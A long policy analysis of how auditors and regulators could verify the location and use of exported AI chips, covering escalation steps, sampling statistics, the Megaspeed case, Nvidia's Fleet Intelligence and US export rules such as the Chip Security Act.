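A government should respond to a flag with checks that cost almost nothing and send inspectors only if those checks don't resolve it, roughly as Avellar and Grunewald recommend. No government appears to have adopted a complete sequence of steps, but the table below shows what one based on their procedures might look like. The deadline of 24 to 48 hours for returning a chip comes from them, and the other deadlines are illustrative.

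| Step | Who acts | Deadline | What settles the matter | What escalates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic recheck | Monitoring software | 2 days | Later readings fit the registry | The odd reading persists |
| 2. Registry correction | Registry staff | 2 days | An unrecorded repair, move or amendment explains it | No record explains it |
| 3. Question to the operator | Auditor | 7 days | Documents that agree with someone else's records | Silence, or documents that conflict |
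| 4. Remote video | Auditor, through fixed cameras | 2 days | The servers are in their racks and running | Empty racks or a failed camera |
| 5. Auditor-directed walkthrough | Auditor, with site staff holding the camera | 3 days | A random sample of chips matches the registry | Refusal, delay or missing chips |
| 6. Return of selected chips | Owner ships them to a US embassy, consulate or trade office | 24–48 hours | The right chips arrive and prove their identity | A late, missing or altered chip |
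| 7. On-site inspection | BIS or an accredited auditor | 14 days | The count is right and sampled chips pass attestation | Missing chips, replicas or blocked access |
| 8. Referral to the authority | Auditor to BIS, then BIS to the Justice Department | 1 day after the finding | BIS closes the case or imposes a penalty | Signs of a deliberate violation |

An overuse flag follows the same first three steps. After that, the auditor examines the customer's logs and bills instead of looking for the chip in its rack, because seeing the chip does not show how many hours it ran.

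A case that used every deadline in full would take about a month, which gives a guilty operator time to prepare. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly had thousands of replicas ready for visitors. When the evidence is already strong, the auditor should skip questioning the owner and go straight to an unannounced inspection or to BIS. For instance, if a chip registered in Johor proves its identity to a landmark in Hong Kong within 1 ms, asking the owner about it first would only warn them.

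### Asking the right company

A useful question specifies the chips, the dates and the readings. For example, "Where are these 16 chips, which stopped answering on 4 May?" calls for a repair record, a transfer document or a new address, whereas an operator could answer "Where are your chips?" with a general assurance. The auditor can then compare the reply with records the operator does not control, such as the manufacturer's record of a warranty replacement.

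Serial numbers can help investigators trace hardware to its buyer. Gigabyte at first declined to tell reporters who had bought the restricted rack they had traced to Shanghai. According to Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*, the company later used serial numbers to find that it had shipped the equipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte still does not know how the servers reached China, but an investigator can now question a named buyer.

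### Looking through a camera

Remote video inspection is possible only at sites where cameras are already installed. Avellar and Grunewald want each camera to hold an identity certificate in its hardware, add the time and location to its footage, and be in view of at least one other camera, so that anyone who covered or moved it would appear on another camera's footage. Such cameras may be hard to buy. The IAEA's purpose-built models are not commercially available, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the best ordinary model they found records location and time.

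The main danger is a fake video feed, which AI can now generate live. The auditor should therefore control the encrypted connection and ask staff to do things they could not have rehearsed. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest borrowing a nuclear safeguards system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items, so a forger would have to fake the video and the laser data at the same time.

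An auditor-directed walkthrough needs no fixed cameras. An employee carries a camera, and the auditor decides where to go. The employee shows the outside of the building, holds up a code the auditor has just supplied, and opens whichever racks the auditor picks.

A good replica of a server would look real on either kind of video. To check for a replica, the auditor could ask the employee to disconnect a particular idle server while the monitor is timing its chips. If the eight chips registered to that server stop responding just then, they are probably inside it. An accomplice elsewhere could switch off the real server at the same time, but would have to do so within seconds.

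### Calling chips back

A return request tests directly whether the owner still has the chips. If 200 chips at a site had stopped reporting and the owner had sold half of them, it would have only about a 3% chance of still holding all five chips in a random sample.

The deadline of 24 to 48 hours is meant to prevent owners from fetching a chip from abroad, but a flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes only about six hours, and a smuggler could bring back a single chip in hand luggage. Avellar and Grunewald propose that owners use an established courier such as DHL or FedEx, which makes it harder to send the chip from an unauthorised place. Requesting several chips at once would also help.

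They expect little disruption for owners, because data centres already replace failed chips. That seems right for servers with removable chips. But in a rack such as the GB300 NVL72, a technician may have to take out a whole tray, including chips that nobody requested.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, embassies would first need secure storage, standard intake procedures and staff who can recognise a swapped serial number or a replica. The staff would also need a compatible server to run the chip and request attestation. Few trade offices have one, so it might be cheaper to equip one laboratory in each region, though a longer journey would weaken the test.

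### Sending inspectors

Before a visit, the company sends the inspectors its export licence, end-use statement, inventory, rack map and delivery records. Avellar and Grunewald would also require the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors, to guard against the kind of impersonation that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. For an unannounced visit, inspectors would have to collect all this on arrival or rely on the registry.

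On site, the inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment works. They take photos of what they verified, stamped with the time and place, and save screenshots of the inventory. Their report lists the chips checked, any discrepancies, the company's explanations and any further action they recommend.

Inspectors without a list of serial numbers can still check a building's size. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a building too small for the chips supposedly inside it is evidence of a violation. This check would have applied in the Super Micro case. In a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes, prosecutors say the Southeast Asian buyer had no capacity to store or use the quantities it ordered.

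An inspection can only show what was at a site on the day of the visit. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions schemes in which people took chips out of servers after an inspection. Epoch AI describes a broker calling himself William, whose $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff. His 2,400 chips are still counted as allegedly smuggled in Epoch AI's database, which excludes attempts known to have failed. A site that has just passed an inspection should therefore remain eligible for another the following week.

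### Auditing an overuse flag

The natural response to an overuse flag is a compute-provisioning audit, Avellar and Grunewald's term for the twice-yearly check of each customer's total against its bills. They would limit the audits to customers in high-risk countries that exceed some number of GPU-hours a quarter, but they don't specify the number.

A flagged project needs a faster version. The Johor customer declared 720,000 allocated GPU-hours, and the provider logged 1,080,000. The auditor might give the provider a week to supply the project's raw logs and invoices. Several explanations fit the same total, and the details separate them:

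| What the logs and bills contain | Likely explanation | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for 45 days, all billed to the customer | The customer extended the rental | Asks for an amended declaration |
| 1,500 chips for 30 days, all billed to the customer | The customer added 500 undeclared chips | Asks what they were running |
| 720,000 hours billed, and 500 chips logged twice | A logging error | Has the provider correct the log |
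| 720,000 hours billed to the customer and 360,000 to another company | An undeclared second customer | Identifies that company and refers the case if it is barred |

In the routine procedure the provider does the arithmetic, which makes the result unreliable if the provider helped to hide the work. The auditor can recalculate some days from the raw logs and compare the results with the rack power meter readings. If the provider had altered the data for six of the 45 days, checking ten days at random would have an 80% chance of including at least one altered day.

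If the rule concerns FLOP, the auditor also needs the chips' utilisation. Avellar and Grunewald allow a default figure when nobody has measured it. If an overrun disappears under another plausible default, the auditor should ask for counter readings before referring the case to BIS.

### How many chips to check

Auditors rarely need to check every chip. If 5% of a site's chips are missing, each chip chosen at random from the registry has a 95% chance of being there. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is

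1 − (1 − share missing)<sup>chips checked</sup>

For 59 chips this is 1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 95%. The number needed depends far more on the share missing than on the size of the site:

| Share of chips missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures are for large sites. At a site with only 100 chips, checking 45 would be enough to detect five missing ones, because each check noticeably shortens the list of chips left.

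If all 59 sampled chips are present, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% are missing. At a site with 10,000 chips, nearly 500 could still be missing, worth about $20 million at $40,000 each. A large site therefore needs a larger sample if the aim is to limit the number of chips lost.

How the auditor draws the sample matters as much as its size. The auditor has to select the 59 chips from the registry, because a sample picked while walking through the hall can't include missing chips. The operator should learn the selection as late as possible.

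The chips should also come from different servers. Smugglers tend to take whole servers, so the eight chips in one server are usually all present or all gone. If 5% of the servers were missing, checking all 64 chips in eight servers would have only about a 34% chance of revealing it.

### Why some audits must be random

The pilot's random checks should continue once the monitor is in use, because visiting only flagged sites never reveals what the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor covers 1,000 sites and flags 20, and auditors find diversion at ten of those. They also visit 100 of the other 980 sites, chosen at random, and find diversion at two. That suggests about 20 missed sites, which would mean the monitor caught only a third of the diverting sites. With just two cases the estimate is rough, and the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about two to 70. Even so, the auditors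 have learned that the monitor has a serious gap, and they have two cases they can study to find the cause.

Random audits can also reach an operator that has worked out how to avoid a flag. If auditors visit a random tenth of unflagged sites each year, such an operator has a 41% chance of at least one visit in five years. The same staff must also inspect flagged sites, so a programme with 100 inspections a year might reserve 20 for sites chosen at random. It could make sites with large orders or new owners more likely to be chosen, as long as it records each site's chance of selection and adjusts for it when estimating how much the monitor misses.

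Sampling from a registry misses any building that nobody registered. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. For chips, this information would include customs data, electricity use and tips from employees.

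### What the Megaspeed case shows

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, is the largest public example of a gap between the number of chips a customer imported and the number an inspector counted. It has denied wrongdoing, and nobody has announced charges against it.

The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) takes its timeline from a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The steps are similar to those in the table, but they took many months.

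Bloomberg took its figure of at least 136,000 imported GPUs from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to a summary of its reporting by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Those records show how many GPUs entered the two countries, but not where they are now. Nvidia's staff counted about 86,000 when they visited. The difference of about 50,000 needs to be explained, but it is not a count of smuggled chips.

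Some of the missing chips may have been in storage. MEXC also relays that Nvidia staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips at Megaspeed's data centres, although that line made up more than half of the imports. An Nvidia official said the company had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the stored chips made up the difference. Without a count of the stored chips, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap they explain. It is also unclear whether the 86,000 already includes them.

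Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. He said data centres often keep computers in boxes for weeks or months, and that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. "We got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes," he said. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then barred further sales.

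The boxes are a plausible innocent explanation for the gap, so an auditor would have needed to open them. Because access was blocked, the inspection was incomplete, and finding no proof is much weaker evidence of innocence than a full count would have been. The blocked access also weakens the official's assurance about the warehouses, if Huang was describing the same visits. It is not evidence that the boxes were empty, since a company may have confidential customers or resent the intrusion.

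Nvidia's ban on purchases by the company was a reasonable response to an incomplete inspection, but it did not locate any chips and may not have ended deliveries. The customs records included another batch of Blackwell hardware in the autumn of 2025, months after the ban. That batch may have come from another supplier or an earlier order.

Restricted servers later turned up in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center linked* notes that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed directly diverted chips there. According to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*, Singapore's police found too little evidence that Huang had made false statements when buying servers, but they warned her for deliberately playing down her role at the company. The police are still investigating Megaspeed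 and six other people.

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist (The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*). They now need a licence for US goods, and BIS reviews their applications with a presumption of denial. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, because it omits a designation that extends such restrictions to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware disagreed, because other US rules already cover those chips worldwide (*US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Either way, a listing restricts future purchases and does not establish what happened to past ones.

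### What BIS can handle

BIS could not inspect every flagged site. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald expect it to be short of resources even if Congress agrees. They also describe its technology as outdated. Quarterly visits to the 55 approved data centres operating in Malaysia would take 220 inspections a year, equal to more than a fifth of the number of checks BIS made worldwide in 2021.

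The early steps make the workload more manageable. Suppose software opens 1,000 cases a year and each of the first four steps settles 60% of the cases that reach it. About 26 would remain for walkthroughs, returns and inspections. If an inspection took two people a week, including travel and the report, 26 inspections would take one person about a year. Inspecting all 1,000 would take BIS roughly 40 people working for a year. The 60% is a guess, and serious cases would take far longer than a week, but most of the reduction in work comes from settling simple errors before anyone travels.

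### Auditors paid by the companies they check

Suppliers already do some of this checking. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) cites a report that Super Micro and Dell, at Nvidia's request, checked whether buyers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. Suppliers know their products and customers, but they also profit from further sales. Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest buyer in the region. Prosecutors later charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting servers.

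Personal ties can create a conflict too. Huang told senators that he had been in a relationship with Alice Huang, which he had not disclosed to Nvidia's board, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. He said he did not believe he had given her sensitive information. Huang also portrayed Teter as responsible for export compliance at Nvidia, but Teter told lawmakers that he was not in charge of it. An audit programme should name the person who can stop a shipment, and that person should not answer to the sales department.

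Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors, who could carry out almost any of the checks they propose. No such system exists yet, but one would add staff without enlarging BIS, and local firms might be better than BIS at reading company records in their own countries.

Private auditors have a conflict of interest if the company they audit chooses and pays them, because a strict auditor may lose the client. BIS could reduce this conflict by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fund that all chip owners pay into. It could also rotate auditors and bar them from selling consulting services to the companies they audit.

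BIS would still need to repeat some audits. If an auditor falsified 5% of its reports, repeating 59 of its audits at random would give BIS a 95% chance of finding at least one false report, as in the chip example, provided the repeat visit could reveal the falsehood. Withdrawing accreditation from an auditor caught this way would hurt its business far more than losing a single client.

Government checks can also raise doubts. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's inquiry. The department published its timeline partly to answer what it called inaccurate reports. Publishing how many cases are open and for how long would make such disputes easier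 to settle.

### The operator's answer

An operator needs a fair chance to explain a flag. Avellar and Grunewald let the company give its explanation in the inspection report, but the operator should be able to reply much earlier. The auditor could share the readings and dates behind the flag but not the threshold, because knowing it would help a smuggler stay just below it. Someone who did not raise the flag should review a disputed finding, and the operator should receive written notice when a case closes in its favour.

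Seven days may be too short for some replies. Diaz Trade Law, the firm that wrote The Legal 500's account, advises companies to bring in lawyers before they answer a records request, schedule a check or sit for an interview. The auditor should not treat a request for more time as evasion, but could ask for a quick video check so that the chips cannot disappear during the delay.

A mistake can have serious consequences even without a formal penalty. The same firm warns that a supplier can cut off a customer with no public notice. Alibaba disputed one of the November listings, calling the inclusion of its Singaporean subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a mistake and saying the company had never diverted controlled chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. An operator that can respond only after a cut-off may lose customers over an error that one repair record would have cleared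 up.

### Feeding the results back

Each closed case should make the monitor a little more accurate. Suppose auditors close 200 cases in a quarter. They trace 120 to late repair records, 50 to network faults and 25 to late reports of permitted moves, and find five real diversions, so precision is 2.5%. If technicians reported repairs on the day they made them, those 120 cases would disappear and precision would rise to about 6%, without changing the threshold or missing any real diversions. The network faults need a different fix, such as a landmark on a better route.

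Missed cases matter more for setting the threshold. If random audits keep finding diversion at sites whose readings fell just short of a flag, the threshold is too strict. If the sites where audits find diversion had normal readings, loosening the threshold would only add false flags, and the auditors should look for a way someone could have fooled the test.

Some cases will stay unresolved, as Megaspeed's has so far. They belong in their own category, which should record the number of unexplained chips. Those chips should stay on the registry so that a later response from any of them reopens the case. Counting unresolved cases as false positives would make the monitor look worse than it is and might lead staff to relax a test that was working, while counting them as violations would exaggerate its precision and be unfair to the operator.

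## Who runs the monitoring, under what law, and what it may see

An auditor can only use records that somebody has collected and is willing, or legally obliged, to share. The organisations with the best data often have the most to lose by reporting a problem. Chipmakers hold the keys and serial numbers, cloud providers hold the logs and customers' names, and governments hold the export licences.

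| Operator | What it can see | Incentive to report a problem | Trust abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Keys, serial numbers, first buyers, and readings from customers that install its software | Mixed: it risks penalties if it stays silent and sales if it speaks | Low in China, higher among existing customers |
| Cloud provider | Allocation logs, bills and customers' identities | Weak: a report may cost it a customer or expose its own violation | Depends on where it has its headquarters |
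| Government | Licences, shipment filings and whatever the law compels others to supply | Strong, apart from diplomatic and commercial pressure | Low where other governments suspect spying |
| Private auditor | Whatever the audited company or the law opens to it | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Moderate, especially for a local firm |
| International body | Whatever its members agree to share | Strong on paper, but it needs members' cooperation | Potentially the highest, though none exists for AI chips |

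Nvidia's public statements about Megaspeed show why a chipmaker's incentives matter. In the autumn, Jensen Huang said of Megaspeed, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 3 December he told senators that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. Both statements could be true if "deployments" meant only the chips already in racks, but anyone who heard only the first would have thought there was nothing left to investigate.

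Dividing the work is probably best. BIS could hold the registry, the chipmaker could supply attestation, and two unrelated organisations could run the landmarks. Cloud providers would keep the detailed logs and send out totals for accredited auditors to check. This would be slower than giving everything to Nvidia, but a dishonest participant would have to contradict someone else's records. Also, no single organisation would have a full picture of every customer's business.

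### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The chipmaker Nvidia runs the closest thing to a working monitor, an optional service called Fleet Intelligence that lets data-centre operators watch the health of their GPUs. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and released it for general use, free of charge, in May 2026. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends readings to a service that Nvidia hosts. The agent cannot change anything on the server, and its source code is public.

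Nvidia (2026) says the agent monitors each GPU's power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and errors, and the server's processor, disk and network use. It does not list location. The service also runs attestation once a day or on request. For this, the agent collects measurements of the GPU's configuration, signed with a certificate on the chip, and a second Nvidia service compares them with expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

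According to Nvidia, this attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. H100s and H200s can join the service without it, but the service then has to accept whatever serial number the server's software reports. Passing attestation confirms only a chip's identity and configuration, not its location or whether its utilisation readings are genuine.

Nvidia does not explain in its documentation how the service estimates location. The dashboard sorts machines into "compute zones", which can be data centres, states or countries. In version 1.1, customers created the zones and assigned machines to them by hand, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. The dashboard could have shown a server in Johor only because someone had assigned it to a Johor zone. Since version 1.4.1 the agent has assigned zones automatically, but Nvidia does not describe the method in the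 release notes.

The only account of how the software locates chips comes from the press. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relays a Reuters report that the software times messages between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers. Reuters said the location estimate is roughly as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. That would usually distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Johor from Singapore.

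Nvidia's documentation, including the user guide and release notes, does not describe any feature that compares a chip's location with an authorised site or its use with a declaration, or that flags a mismatch. The service has no field for an authorised site or declared use. Its built-in alerts cover faults, heat, power and lost contact with the agent, and customers can add their own, for example for underused chips.

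Someone could build both comparisons on top of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. According to its release notes, version 1.5 added inventory reports with Nvidia's digital signature, and version 1.6 opened all the data to outside software. An auditor could export each machine's "last seen" time to find silent chips, or convert the utilisation history into running GPU-hours. The signature shows that nobody altered a report after Nvidia issued it, but the underlying data still come from the customer's server.

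The software would need other changes first. Customers can mute an alert across their whole fleet, which is reasonable for a warning about disk space but not for one that 200 chips have left the country. The data also need cleaning. In version 1.3, Nvidia fixed a fault that gave GB200 GPUs duplicate serial numbers in the inventory. Before that fix, a registry check for two chips with the same identity would have flagged every affected machine.

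### From an optional tool to a requirement

As Jacobs pointed out when Nvidia introduced the service, it could do little about smuggling while it was optional, because smugglers would not install it. Since then, Nvidia has reportedly required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they want to become official partners, which brings preferred access to its chips. Then, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the service.

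Customers will use Nvidia's software to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to the announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. This wording suggests that customers show the results to an auditor, rather than Nvidia monitoring the chips continuously. Tom's Hardware had reported shortly before that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

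TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor a method for checking location during audits. TechRadar adds that the company disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty. It is also unclear how Nvidia would notice incomplete enrolment. A provider with 10,000 chips could install the agent on 9,000 and sell the rest, and the dashboard would show no problem. Comparing enrolled serial numbers with sales records would reveal the gap if the provider had bought the chips through a channel Nvidia can trace.

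The tool still monitors only about 100,000 GPUs, which is at most about half a percent of those in approved countries if Nvidia's "tens of millions" means at least 20 million. The new requirement should raise that share, but it leaves out American cloud companies and businesses that buy chips for their own use.

Nvidia also said it would create the post of chief compliance officer, reporting to both the chief executive and the board. Reporting to the board is useful because it lets the officer raise problems that involve the chief executive. It would help if Nvidia also said whether the officer could stop a sale.

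### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from a company policy into a legal duty. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a detailed text of the measure offered on 28 June, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether a chip had gone to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the secretary adds.

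For most sites, showing that chips are not in a particular country is easier than confirming their address. The mechanism for the Johor chips, for example, would only have to show that they were not in China.

The text permits several methods:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the secretary considers reliable;
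- timed messages to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method, or combination, that the secretary finds can show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone astray.

The secretary could require different methods in different regions or from different companies. A US cloud company might only have to certify its inventory, while a new reseller in a high-risk country might have to accept both timing checks and visits.

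In this version, Commerce's final rule "may", but need not, require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, including when there are signs of tampering. If Commerce adopted this duty, it would cover much more than known diversions, because it would also apply to chips whose delays leave their location unresolved. If 1% of a million chips gave unresolved results in a quarter, BIS could receive reports on 10,000 chips. The text would first allow companies a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, so the number of reports would depend heavily on how long Commerce made that period.

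The same text would let the secretary keep a registry of each product's location and current end user, and require designers, sellers, distributors and others in the supply chain to supply the information. This power extends to chips that have already left the country. The duty to have a mechanism seems narrower because it arises when someone exports or transfers a chip, so an H100 that has stayed in the same foreign rack since 2023 might never need one.

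Under the June text, nothing in the bill directs the secretary to require remote kill switches, geofences that limit where a chip works, location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or any mechanism that meaningfully weakens a chip's security. Supporters often describe the bill as ruling out kill switches, which is nearly right, but that clause does not ban them, and another preserves the secretary's existing enforcement powers. The bill also would not apply to chips inside the United States, so if a smuggler bought chips in California, it would not cover them until they were abroad.

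If the bill kept its June timetable and became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. It would then reassess the methods every year for several years and could add stronger ones. The secretary could waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and other legal powers could not deal with competing foreign chips.

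As of 4 December 2026, the Act was close to passage but not yet law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congressional leaders had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so passage is likely. Eastland's sources said that the attached measures had changed little, but the details above come from the June version and could differ from the final one.

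Accounts of the earlier House vote are easy to confuse because three chip bills have moved together. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced versions of all three with significant bipartisan support, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). American Compass, a conservative think tank, cites the 42–2 vote of 21 January 2026, which was on the AI Overwatch Act, a bill to restrict chip sales to China, and not on the Chip Security Act.

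### The BIS remote-access rule

BIS's rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, covers who uses a chip, while the Chip Security Act deals with its location. Under the BIS rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to a customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another restricted country.

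The duty still applies after the chips are delivered. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, it covers anyone who possesses the chips, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing them. American operators are not exempt. If an operator in Johor rents its chips to local companies for a year and then signs a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission.

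Exporters' records of a data centre's customer checks should show whether companies from restricted countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, that is a red flag that the exporter has to resolve before it ships anything (National Law Review, 2026). A provider that keeps its customers' names confidential may therefore not get any chips.

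The problem remains when the customer is an intermediary. Suppose a Singaporean software firm rents 400 B200s, or 14.4 million TPP, and uses them to train a model for a client in Shenzhen. The firm may be a permitted customer, but the computing power is for a Chinese company. The data centre's logs would show only the firm's account, so the exporter would also need to know about the firm's clients.

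Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. BIS describes these data centres as providing "significant" computing power but does not define the word. WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. Exporters and operators can comment on the rule until 19 January.

The rule could face a court challenge. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress never passed it. WilmerHale therefore doubts that the agency clearly has the power to impose every part of the rule. Congress may settle some of this soon, since the AI Overwatch Act has its own provisions on remote access and is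 part of the same defence package.

Neither the BIS rule nor the June text of the Chip Security Act requires anyone to measure GPU-hours.

| | Chip Security Act (June 2026 text) | BIS remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Awaiting passage in the defence bill | In force since 19 November |
| Main question | Has the chip gone to a destination of concern? | Does a restricted company get more than 12 million TPP? |
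| Evidence | Audits, inventories, certificates or message delays | Contracts, chip counts and customers' ownership |
| Measurement of GPU-hours | Not required | Not required |

The monthly reports on chips for US-headquartered companies in the five newly listed countries must give the companies, destination, product, quantity, total processing performance (TPP) and date. They do not have to include serial numbers or hours of use, so they could help check a registry's totals but not fill in its entries or test a compute declaration.

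An older BIS rule comes closer to requiring a measurement. It can require a licence if a restricted company is the remote user of more than 50% of a data centre's "total compute". Suppose such a company rents 400 of a centre's 1,000 chips and runs them all day, while other customers run the remaining 600 half the time. The company has 40% of the capacity but 57% of the running hours, so an operator near the limit would be wise to calculate both.

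For now, a monitor that flags excess GPU-hours would need to be authorized by a contract, like the lender's condition on Nscale, or by a future law. The Chip Security Act's later reviews would cover methods to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, which might include a usage meter.

### Feasibility, cost and back doors

The June text partly addresses the Semiconductor Industry Association's doubts about feasibility. It requires only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, and it accepts an inventory or a visit in place of timed messages. Nvidia also weakened the objection when it told its own customers to install tracking software. But this shows only that companies can deploy the software, not how accurate it is near a border or how well it works against a smuggler.

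Infobae reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found timing to be the cheapest of the bill's options, which fits a rough calculation. If 1,000 foreign sites each needed a quarterly inspection that took two people one week, the 4,000 inspections a year would occupy about 160 people full time. At $200,000 a person, including overheads, they would cost $32 million a year before travel, compared with a highest estimate of $12.5 million for running a landmark network. The gap would widen as the number of sites grew, because one landmark can serve every data centre nearby.

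That comparison leaves out the staff who would follow up timing flags. Inspections also provide evidence that timing cannot, such as whether the servers are replicas. The June text would require Commerce to study the costs before choosing the methods. In later reviews, Commerce would also estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale, which is the figure most needed in the debate about deterrence.

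Both Chinese authorities and Nvidia have objected to back doors in chips. Chinese authorities have alleged that Nvidia's chips contain them, which the company denies, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. Nvidia argued against kill switches in August 2025, saying that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" and that such features would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

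That argument is strong against a kill switch, since an attacker who gained control of one could shut down a hospital's or a bank's servers. It is much weaker against a location check, because a chip can sign a random number and return it without accepting outside commands. At worst, a stolen landmark key would produce false readings or let an outsider learn roughly where some chips are.

Monitoring software still creates some risk because it runs on every server and talks to the internet. Nvidia's release notes for version 1.2 list several security fixes, including one that blocked outside access to part of the agent in some installations. Publishing the agent's code helps because customers can see what it collects, and they can check by writing sample output to a local file. They cannot inspect the chip's firmware in the same way, so a government that suspects a hidden function in the chip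 cannot rule it out from the agent's code or the chipmaker's denial.

### How little the monitor needs to know

Customers worry instead that monitoring will reveal details of their business. The two flags need much less information than a service such as Fleet Intelligence collects.

| | Location flag | Compute flag |
|---|---|---|
| Needed every time | The chip's identity, its signed answer, the delay and the permitted area | A coded customer identifier, total GPU-hours and the declared total |
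| Needed only in an audit | Network routes, repair records and video | Allocation logs, bills and possibly utilisation |
| Not needed | The customer's name and what the chip is doing | The customer's code and data |
| Smallest useful answer | Consistent, elsewhere or unresolved | Within the limit or over it |

Storing ten readings a minute from each of 1,000 chips would produce 432 million values in 30 days. The compute flag needs only 30 daily totals, or four or five weekly ones, so the detailed readings can stay with the provider unless they are needed for an audit. Fleet Intelligence keeps data for 365 days by default, but customers can change that period, which makes it better suited to maintenance than to auditing.

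Aggregation hides each customer's use less well when there are few customers. If a data centre has only two customers and publishes its total hours, each can subtract its own use and learn the other's. The totals should therefore go to the auditor and not to the customers.

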